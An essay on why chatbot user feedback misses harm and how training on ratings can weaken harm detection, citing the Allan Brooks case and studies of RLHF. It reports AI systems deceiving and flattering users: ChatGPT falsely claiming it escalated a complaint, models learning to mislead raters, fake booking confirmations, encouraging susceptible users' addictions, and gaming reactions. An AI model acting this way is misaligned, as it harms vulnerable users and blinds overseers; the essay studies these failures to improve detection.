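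Part of the harm also falls on people outside the conversation. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister because a chatbot told him he was right, the sister is worse off, but she doesn't know about the chatbot and can't rate its response. The sycophantic model was also significantly less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. User feedback can't directly record this kind of harm, however many users respond.

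### Allan Brooks tries to report his delusion

Allan Brooks, the Canadian businessman whose support ticket came up earlier, had little reason to complain while his delusion lasted. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the following three weeks, its answers convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption behind global payments, and that he had to warn the authorities. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, puts his use at 300 hours in 21 days. He also bought a paid subscription when ChatGPT suggested it. Measures based on engagement or revenue would have counted him among the most satisfied customers.

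According to Tech Justice Law Project, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. On 19 May he told it that his brother thought he was in some sort of mania. His brother had noticed the harm during the crisis, but he was not the user, so he couldn't report it through the feedback channel. Brooks stopped believing in his discoveries when he described them to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero.

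Brooks then wanted to alert OpenAI so that it could protect other users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole exchange of more than a million words, described it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Brooks first asked ChatGPT itself to report the problem, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked about his report hours later, ChatGPT told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that a human would review the conversation as a high-severity incident.

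None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot start a human review, and according to Futurism, it can't see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation either. Nolan (2025) recounts in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the answers were so convincing that Adler began to doubt his own knowledge of the system and asked OpenAI. The company confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability.

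A false confirmation is worse for harm detection than a missing report button. Someone who can't find a way to report may keep looking, but someone who believes a report has gone through will probably stop. Brooks was sceptical enough to try another way to report. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

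Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support desk. He offered full transcripts, described a severe psychological impact and warned that others might not get away in time. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it kept about him. He asked whether anyone had read his email and requested that it go to the Trust & Safety team, which handles harmful uses and effects of the product. He then received a general explanation of why chatbots make things up and a suggestion to press thumbs-down on incorrect or otherwise problematic responses.

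That suggestion matches OpenAI's standard advice to users, which is to flag unsafe replies with the thumbs-down button or the report form. But Brooks had already given the company far more information than a thumbs-down could. He had noticed the harm, blamed the product and written in, and the company still nearly missed it. According to Tech Justice Law Project, a support agent eventually acknowledged that his experience went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

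OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress, with help from mental health experts, and now encourages breaks in long sessions. The statement did not address the replies from support.

Adler also ran some of OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that label text, on one of the conversations. They flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for excessive validation and 86% for unwavering agreement. He argues that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not set up a response to what they flagged. Such a check could have raised an alarm while Brooks was still delighted with ChatGPT. But Adler already knew that this conversation had gone badly. To judge the classifiers as a detector, OpenAI would also need to know how often they flag harmless conversations.

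### Harm can arrive as praise, or go elsewhere

OpenAI's first warnings of this kind of harm came from delighted users. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as nobody ever had. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this was how the behaviour came to the company's attention. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for psychological distress.

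The emails were useful because somebody read them. A satisfaction dashboard would have counted them as positive feedback, and a company that sends only complaints to its safety staff would have filtered them out. It may be worth having investigators read a random sample of praise as well as complaints.

Other people turn to fellow sufferers. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Discord support group for people who have had such experiences with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. One member, James, recalled enjoying every prompt while he believed he was talking to a digital god, so he was unlikely to give a thumbs-down. Some people in this state have needed hospital treatment, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Patients in psychiatric wards are also unlikely to report the problem to the chatbot's developer.

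It is hard to say how many such cases there are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. The estimate shows how large the group at risk is, and how little a company can infer from receiving few complaints. It doesn't count the people ChatGPT has harmed, since many of these users would be ill anyway. It also comes from OpenAI itself, and in an article from Santa Clara University, Adler cautions that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

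### What users notice that AI judges miss

Although users overlook a lot, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a good reason not to replace their feedback with an AI model's review of conversations. The researchers asked a model to improve each flawed answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without, and then checked whether the revision had fixed the fault.

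In the more controlled half of the study, the researchers had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, plant faults in good answers and write feedback on them. The answers were to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and the model damaged them in four ways, such as reversing a condition or leaving out an essential detail. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing a few words and deletes every account. When the same model later tried to repair the answers, it fixed 95.6% of the faults with the feedback and 86.3% without it. For a small model, Qwen3-8B, the feedback raised the rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

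The other half used complaints from 1,000 real conversations. Feedback raised the rate of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less certain because an AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. Its kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with a good 0.81 on the planted faults. The comparison on real conversations also somewhat favours feedback by design, because the judge checked both revisions against the complaint but only one was written with access to it.

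A separate comparison matters more for harm detection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the corrected or the uncorrected answer was better. This time the judge saw only the question and the two answers. On real conversations, it preferred the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In the rest, it chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie.

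Liu and colleagues had earlier found something similar. They used a reward model to compare an answer written in response to a user's complaint with one that the same model wrote from scratch. The reward model preferred the answer based on the complaint in 19% of cases, and in 48% when its input included the complaint. They concluded that user feedback gives mixed results in training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that such tests undervalue feedback because the judge lacks information that the user has.

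They also found that a model is worse at judging answers to problems it has trouble solving itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from the small model, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on problems where it had needed feedback. An AI reviewer may therefore be worst at catching the mistakes that a similar chatbot makes most persistently. A user who has run the command and lost the accounts has evidence that no reviewer can get from the transcript.

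Some complaints don't point to a fault. In the real conversations, a model classified just under half of the negative feedback as applying to anyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions being vegan. An investigator would have to separate the two kinds, but that work is manageable and worth doing for information that is otherwise hard to get.

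A company that relied on user feedback or AI review alone would miss harms that the other could have caught. The AI graders in the Claude study could detect a delusion that the user was enjoying, and users can spot wrong answers that look fine to an AI judge.

### How likely users are to report each kind of harm

The ranking below is a judgement, because none of these studies counted both harms and complaints in the same group of people. A complaint here means any negative reaction that reaches the company, including a thumbs-down or a protest in the chat.

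| Harm | What the user is likely to do | Chance of a complaint | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answer that soon fails in use, such as code that does not run | Says so in the chat and asks for a fix | Highest | Feedback in chat logs |
| Message or decision that the user regrets | Blames the chatbot, if the user returns to it at all | Moderate | Low ratings from Claude users who expressed regret |
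| Dangerous error that looks right, such as a wrong dose | Complains only after checking elsewhere or getting hurt | Low | Inference |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Protests about message limits or lost conversations | Low, and easy to mistake for demand | Claude conversations |
| Flattering advice about a personal conflict | Rates it higher and comes back | Low | Two experiments with 1,604 people |
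| False belief or delusion | Praises the chatbot, and may complain once the belief collapses | Very low at first | Claude ratings; the Brooks case |
| Harm to someone other than the user | Often nothing, since the user may be pleased | Very low | Experiments on conflicts; praise for improper help in chat logs |
| Crisis or injury that leaves the user unable to write | Nothing, though a relative may try | Very low | Individual cases; inference |

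## How can training on feedback make it worse at revealing harm?

People report some harms far more often than others, and training on their reports mainly reduces the harms they report often. The remaining harms are then mostly ones people seldom report, so the company may hear about a smaller share of them than before.

The company sees the report rate, which is the share of conversations that lead to a report. The report rate depends on quantities that the company can't see directly:

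report rate = (harm rate × sensitivity) + (harmless rate × false alarm rate).

The harm rate is the share of conversations that hurt someone. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that still lead to a report, as when someone presses thumbs-down because an answer was too long. Reports can fall because there is less harm, because people report a smaller share of it, or because they raise fewer false alarms.

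Total reports can fall sharply just because there are fewer false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a million conversations are harmful, and that people report 6.2% of those and one in a thousand of the harmless ones. The company gets 620 genuine reports and 990 false alarms. If training makes answers shorter and halves the false alarms, total reports fall by 31%, even though just as many conversations are harmful.

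Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* starts from the same formula and solves it for the unknown:

harm rate = (report rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

This works only if the sensitivity and the false alarm rate are known. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, points out that they also have to stay the same. A laboratory can check its test on samples from people known to be ill or healthy. A chatbot company relies on its users to detect harm, and each new model can change what they notice.

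The formula also fails if harmful and harmless conversations are equally likely to draw a report, because the denominator is then zero. For some harms it may be negative. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users adopted false beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If those users rate as often as everyone else, they press thumbs-down less often than unharmed users, and a fall in thumbs-down ratings could mean that more people are being misled.

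### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 of a company's 1,000,000 conversations in one month are harmful. In 6,000 of them, the harm is easy to notice, such as a program that deletes the wrong files, and users report 10%. In the other 4,000, the harm is hard to notice, such as flattering advice that damages a friendship, and users report 0.5%. Assuming no false alarms, the company gets 600 reports of the first kind and 20 of the second.

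The company then trains on the reports. The next month also has a million conversations, but noticeable harms have fallen to 1,200 and hard-to-notice harms have risen to 6,000. The last row of the table shows what happens if hard-to-notice harms rise to 9,000 instead.

| | Noticeable harms | Hard-to-notice harms | All harms | Reports | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 620 | 6.2% |
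| After training | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 150 | 2.1% |
| After training, worse case | 1,200 | 9,000 | 10,200 | 165 | 1.6% |

In the middle row, reports fall by 76% but harm falls by only 28%. If the company assumed that sensitivity was still 6.2%, it would estimate that about 2,400 people had been harmed, a third of the true number. In the worse case, reports still fall by 73%, even though total harm rises by 2%.

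The company could hardly tell from the totals which outcome had occurred. The worse case has 3,000 more harms but only 15 more reports, and a monthly count of about 150 typically varies by about 12 through chance.

Overall sensitivity fell in this example because noticeable harms went from 60% of all harms to 17%. Users were no less willing to complain, and still reported 10% of noticeable harms and 0.5% of the others.

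### Training removes the faults that people notice

The simplest way this can happen is for training to succeed at reducing noticeable harms. If it had cut those to 1,200 and left the other 4,000 harms unchanged, the company would have received 140 reports of 5,200 harms. Harm would have fallen by 48%, but reports would have fallen by 77%. A manager who mistook the drop in reports for the drop in harm might decide that the company needs fewer people to read complaints.

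The channel would be no worse at picking up hard-to-notice harms, and might be slightly better. If these harms doubled to 8,000, they would add 20 reports in either case. A rise of 20 is easier to spot in a total of 140 than in one of 620, where chance alone typically moves the count by 25. An investigator would also read fewer reports of broken programs before reaching a more worrying message.

Many of the remaining harms build up over time. *Position* (2026), which argues that companies should optimise models for users' well-being, lists regret, hardened beliefs, loss of confidence in one's own abilities and gradual over-reliance. Each reply may seem fine, so a user could rate every one honestly and never report the cumulative harm. Families of people who came to serious harm describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, but rarely a single catastrophic reply.

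Removing obvious faults could also increase the number that go unnoticed, because users have less reason to check a chatbot that rarely makes visible mistakes. If the woman with the blood thinner had never caught the chatbot making a mistake, she might not have gone to the pharmacist. The same wrong dose would then do more harm and produce fewer complaints, even if the model didn't give it more often.

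### The model learns to please or mislead the rater

A model can get fewer complaints about the doses it recommends by recommending the right ones or by explaining wrong ones more convincingly. If users can't tell the difference, they rate both the same, and training makes both more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) shows how this could lower sensitivity. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model built from human judgements. In one part of the study, evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its answers from before training and 65.1% of those from after. The share they did not accept fell from 59% to 35%, so a harm detector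 that relied on them would have lost about two-fifths of its sensitivity.

Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. The reward model imitated human judgements of which answers were right, including the mistaken ones. The evaluators had little time, and users who can run a program or check a source may be harder to fool.

Ratings can rise while answers become more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after RLHF, but misleading language also became more common. The timing of feedback also matters. *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained on immediate ratings with one trained with simulated hindsight. People were more satisfied at first with the model trained on immediate ratings, but it served them less well in the end and they regretted more of their decisions.

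None of this is inevitable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when training makes a model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. If a model agrees with a false belief in a share p of its answers, that share changes by

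p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z,

where m₁ is the average weight of the answers that agree, m₀ is the average weight of those that don't, and Z is the average weight of all answers.

Suppose that the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, that an agreeing answer always scores one point more than a correction, and that β is 1. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%. With β at 2, it rises to 76%. If both kinds of answer score the same, the share stays at 30%, and if corrections always score higher, it falls. If p is close to zero, meaning the model almost never agrees before training, the share changes very little.

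Strong training can favour flattery even when corrections score higher on average. The weight on each answer grows exponentially with its reward, so a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh many honest answers with good ones. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and the model's behaviour shifted towards it.

This may explain why Anthropic's reward model hardly changed the share of disempowering answers in Sharma and colleagues' test. It probably scored those answers about as highly as others. A reward model trained only on the thumbs ratings might well have had a different effect.

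### The model learns to avoid situations that produce ratings

Training on user ratings can reduce bad ratings by favouring answers that nobody rates. Suppose a company counts a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no rating as 0. When the model attempts a difficult task, 2% of users press thumbs-up and 6% press thumbs-down, so an attempt scores −0.04 on average. A vague reply that nobody rates scores 0. Training would then favour the vague reply, even if the attempts were helping most of the users who didn't rate them.

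The same can happen when a company leaves certain conversations out of its training data. A coding model uses tool calls to read files or run programs, and Cursor left out conversations where these calls failed. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Avoidance can reduce harm. If the chatbot told the woman on the blood thinner only that doses vary and she should ask a doctor, that would be safer than stating the wrong dose. But if the two drugs are dangerous together at any dose, the vague reply leaves out the warning she needs. If she takes both and starts to bleed, she may never connect the bleeding with the chatbot, because it told her nothing false.

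A model could also reduce reports by discouraging people from making them. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had passed on his complaint. Nothing suggests that training on ratings taught it to do this, but training that penalised complaints to the company would favour such a reply.

Unlike persuasive wrong answers, avoidance is something a company can often detect by counting how often the model attempts a task, refuses it or asks a question instead. If user reports and attempts both fall by half, the answers the model still gives are probably no safer than before.

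### The company keeps choosing the model with the fewest complaints

A company can also weaken its harm detector without training on any reports, if it uses them to choose between models. One reason is that a model can receive few reports by chance. Suppose the company tests 20 models in 100,000 conversations each, and all have a true rate of 62 reports per 100,000 conversations. The model with the fewest reports will probably get about 48. The company would launch it expecting 23% fewer reports, but the rate would return to about 62.

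Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain how this kind of luck can build up. Researchers usually set aside some of their data as a holdout set and test the finished model on it. The result is trustworthy if they choose the model without looking at that set. If they look at the result, change the model and test it again, their later choices depend on chance features of the holdout set.

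They demonstrated this with random data. They gave each of 20,000 records a random label and 10,000 random numbers, so that no rule could predict the labels of new records more than half the time. They used half the records for training and half as the holdout set. Then they picked 500 of the numbers that happened to match the labels slightly in both halves, and combined them into a single rule. On the holdout set, the rule seemed to be right more than 63% of the time, because it combined many small chance matches with the holdout labels.

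A fixed set of old complaints can fail in the same way. If engineers test one model after another on the same thousand flagged conversations and keep whatever raises the score, the score may improve more than the model does. Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to reuse a holdout set safely by limiting how much each test reveals about it.

In practice, this kind of overfitting is often mild. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five standard image and language tasks and chose their settings using either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the results on every task, but often by less than other chance effects, such as how the researchers had split the data. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as they had all been chosen in the same way. Similarly, *Model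 Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that other researchers built new versions of two heavily used image tests and found little or no overfitting of this kind.

These results are reassuring about luck, but they only partly apply to complaints. In an image test, a picture of a cat has the label "cat" whichever model is being tested. In user feedback, the model influences the label, because a more persuasive answer is less likely to get a complaint.

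Suppose two models each cause 10,000 harms in a million conversations, but people report 6.2% of the harms from one model and only 5% from the other. The company sees 620 reports for the first and 500 for the second, and launches the second. The following month brings another 500 reports, which seems to confirm the choice. Reports from new users can show whether the first result was luck, but not whether the model's faults are harder to notice. If the company made five such choices in a row, each with the same proportional drop in the share of harms reported, reports would fall by about two-thirds without any reduction in harm.

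### Goodhart's law and its variants

This kind of problem is best known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Charles Goodhart, a British economist, originally wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. Here the pattern is that more harmful models draw more complaints.

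*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The lucky winner among 20 equal models is an example of the regressional variant. An imperfect measure is partly noise, so choosing the model with the best score also selects for favourable noise. This always happens to some degree, but it does little damage by itself because the chosen model is usually still better than average.

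In the extremal variant, a relationship that held under ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme scores. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for. A reward model can similarly become unreliable for answers unlike any that people rated. Nie and colleagues saw this at Meta, where a model with an unusually high reward-model score engaged users less than its predecessor.

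The causal variant covers most of what can go wrong with complaints. Anything that stops a harm from leading to a report can reduce reports without reducing the harm. For example, a persuasive wrong answer stops the user from noticing the error, and a false promise to pass on a complaint stops the user from writing in.

Fixing only the noticeable faults also resembles one of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases, in which someone acts on a common cause of both the measure and the goal. For example, general test-taking skills may help the same pupils do well on two different tests. If a teacher then trains pupils in those skills, scores on one test may predict scores on the other less well, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off. Noticeable faults cause both harm and complaints, so removing them can likewise reduce harm while weakening the link between harm and complaints.

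The adversarial variant involves someone with their own goals. It is close to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more a number influences decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it. Campbell thought test scores could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but not once teachers aimed at the scores. Likewise, even if no model learns anything from the feedback, a product team that gets a bonus for fewer complaints might move the report button into a submenu or close tickets early.

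A model could also be the adversary if it deliberately manipulated its ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not test this because models at the time were too weak to do it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Models are far more capable now, so that reason no longer applies.

The harm from Goodhart's law depends on how large the errors in a measure can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are rare and the best scores still mostly indicate good results. If very large errors are common enough, higher scores near the top can go with worse results. When the sensitivity of complaints differs only slightly between models, choosing the model with the fewest complaints should usually work. But if a few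 models are exceptionally good at hiding their faults from users, they will tend to be chosen even if they do the most harm.

### When training does no damage

Training on complaints does not weaken detection if users notice the harm, their reporting habits stay the same and training removes the cause. Suppose training cuts the number of programs that fail to run from 6,000 to 1,200, and users still report 10% of these failures. Reports then fall from 600 to 120, the same 80% drop as in the failures themselves. The total number of reports also stays a reliable measure of harm if every kind of harm falls by the same proportion. If training had cut both kinds in the worked example by 28%, the company would have received 446 reports, and sensitivity would still be 6.2%.

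Complaints often contain what a model needs to fix the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models repaired more faults when they had the user's feedback, although the study tested revising single answers, not training. A thumbs-down contains much less information, and training on it does not favor correct answers over ones that merely look correct.

Reporting habits can change for reasons unrelated to training. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful answers, but some looked for another way to report answers that seemed harmful. When the researchers put a flag next to the thumbs, some participants were unsure how it differed from a thumbs-down. A company that adds such a flag may therefore see fewer thumbs-downs for serious harm even if the model is unchanged. Longer tasks also change the feedback.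 Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours on their own, though each reaction will then be to a finished result.

A fall in reports is more likely to reflect a fall in harm if it matches a known repair. If engineers correct the model's advice on one painkiller, complaints about that advice should fall, but complaints about billing programs should not. The fall is more likely to be misleading if complaints drop across many unrelated subjects and nobody can say what was fixed, or if the model has started attempting fewer tasks.

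Sorting reports by the kind of harm can also help. In the worked example, total reports fell sharply in both outcomes, but reports of hard-to-notice harms rose from 20 to 30 in one and to 45 in the other. An increase of 10 could easily be chance, but an increase of 25 would be hard to dismiss. But sorting works only while people keep reporting the same share of each kind of harm. If the model also became more persuasive, so that users reported only 0.2% of hard-to-notice harms instead of 0.5%, the 9,000 cases would produce 18 reports, two fewer than the company received when there were 4,000 cases.

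## What do experiments show about models trained on human ratings?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to lie about restaurant bookings and to encourage users' addictions, and their ratings went up. The most direct test would be to train a chatbot on the ratings of real people, some of them troubled, and count how many it hurt and how many complained, but that would be expensive and, in the cases that matter most, unethical.

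### A training loop with simulated thumbs

In each round, the chat model talks to many simulated users. A second language model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignore the rest. They chose this indirect method because language models were very bad at imitating people who only occasionally press a feedback button.

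They then update the chat model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Unlike many training methods, which need two answers to the same question and a record of which was better, KTO needs only single answers labelled good or bad, which is what a thumbs button provides. It makes answers like the good ones more likely and those like the bad ones less likely. The updated model then has new conversations, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

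The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training that at first behaved well almost everywhere. Another model generated roughly 130,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user wants | Why bad behaviour gets good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | The user likes hearing that it is fine | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
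| Booking | A flight, room, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | The user cannot see the failure and dislikes hearing about it | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | Help deciding whether to do something risky | Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate later replies higher | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | An opinion on a disputed subject | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

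In one booking conversation, a user wants a table for two at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The reservation system returns an error and an instruction not to give false information. The trained model tells the user that it has booked the table, repeats the date and time, and wishes the couple a lovely evening. The couple would discover at the restaurant that they had no reservation, long after the user had rated the reply.

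Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. To compare behaviour before and after training, the researchers used the highest-rated version, since a company would probably choose it.

Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so it is no surprise that ratings and harm could rise together. It is more informative that the model learned the bad behaviour so quickly, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones.

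### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users, because not everyone who tells a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement. Susceptible users rewarded the model for supporting their harmful urges, and the others rewarded it for sound advice. The model also received notes on each user's background and character, much as a commercial chatbot may remember earlier conversations.

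Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving well with everyone else. The researchers showed this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model helped him look for them. When the notes described him as believing the model's advice was infallible, it told him his staff and family were weak and he should yell at them more often.

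Average ratings would hide this. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 such conversations, 2,000 of them with susceptible users. Before training, it gives everyone sound advice, which the susceptible users rate 4 out of 10 on average and the others rate 8. The overall average is 7.92. After training, the susceptible users get the encouragement they wanted and rate it 9, while the others' ratings stay at 8. The overall average rises slightly to 8.02, even though 2,000 people are now getting dangerous advice.

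Complaints could mislead the company in the same way. If 5% of the susceptible users and 1% of the others had pressed thumbs-down before training, the company would have received 1,080 thumbs-downs. If the susceptible users then stopped complaining, the total would fall by 9%, to 980, while the number of people harmed rose from zero to 2,000. Reading conversations would work much better here, since a random sample of 500 would include about ten with susceptible users.

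In another version of the experiment, the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. Half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than before, possibly because notes describing someone as gullible had made it more careful.

The model targeted susceptible users less precisely when it had little information about them. In two versions without notes, users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation. About 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were about 20% of its conversations with other users. Such a model would hurt more people, but it would also be easier to detect, because some of them would dislike what it told them.

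### Safety training and AI judges had mixed results

Adding standard safety examples to every round of training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In one version, they trained the chat model to avoid the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

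Filtering with the judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chat model still learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour.

Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned a less obvious way to avoid bad ratings. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and had mentioned that reading subtitles might be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the error. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never suspect that this advice had anything to do with the tool failure.

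Williams and colleagues also let their trained models reason privately before answering. The models sometimes wrote openly about manipulating the user, but more often they justified the harmful reply. Searching the reasoning for stated bad intentions would therefore miss many harmful replies.

### Standard tests missed most of the change

The researchers then ran the trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

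| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback on users' work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

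The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. The model trained with added safety examples looked considerably better than the original, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The political model, by contrast, scored worse on sycophantic answers and toxicity.

These tests use general questions, but the model behaved badly only with certain users or in certain situations. To catch it, a tester would need conversations like those in training, which usually only the company has. AI judges could recognise blatant harm in such conversations but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

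### How far can simulated users take the argument?

Williams and colleagues concede that real booking tools don't fail every time and that people who skip their medication don't always feel wonderful afterwards. They also note that finding out how often the harmful behavior occurs in practice would require experiments with real users. Language models played the users in their experiments, and GPT-4o-mini made most of the measurements of harm.

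They reply that the problem can arise even if most users don't behave like the simulated ones. If even a small share of real people reward harmful answers, the model may learn to identify those people and treat them differently. People may reward harmful answers because they like to hear that they are right, because the damage comes later, or because they cannot see what the chatbot did.

This is a good reply to the objection that most people are sensible, but it has limits. The researchers tested the 2% case only in therapy conversations. Their susceptible users also rewarded encouragement consistently, while a real person might want it one day and resent it the next. Most real users never rate anything, but the number of ratings may not be the main obstacle. If 2% of a service's 100 million users were susceptible, and each got one reply a day and rated one in a thousand, the company would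 still receive 2,000 ratings from them every day.

The loop also gave user ratings more influence than some companies do. Williams and colleagues used ratings alone in their main experiments. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chat model on hearts, they combined the hearts score with helpfulness and safety scores, which together carried much more weight. Adding safety examples is only a rough substitute for a separate safety score.

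The effect of model size is harder to assess. The researchers saw similar behaviour in three of Google's Gemma 2 models. The largest has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 8 billion for the main model. All of these are far weaker than current models. A stronger model might resist harmful training better, but it would probably also be better at identifying susceptible users. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their own training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on short conversations.

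### Meta's experiment with real hearts

Han and colleagues had real users try two models trained on heart reactions. The model trained with a smaller weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the model without this training, and the one with a larger weight received 28% more. Their average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and both also scored worse on safety.

The heavily trained model also learned the trick of saying goodbye to get hearts. People often give a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of the model's replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it kept saying goodbye when the user had shown no sign of wanting to leave. The researchers reported no visible trick of this kind in the more lightly trained model, although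 the share of its replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, to 2.0%.

Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This could make harm harder to detect, because users complain in the conversation much more often than through a button, and they have less reason to continue after a reply that closes the conversation. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether complaints fell. They found the goodbyes by reading replies, whereas the count of hearts showed only an improvement.

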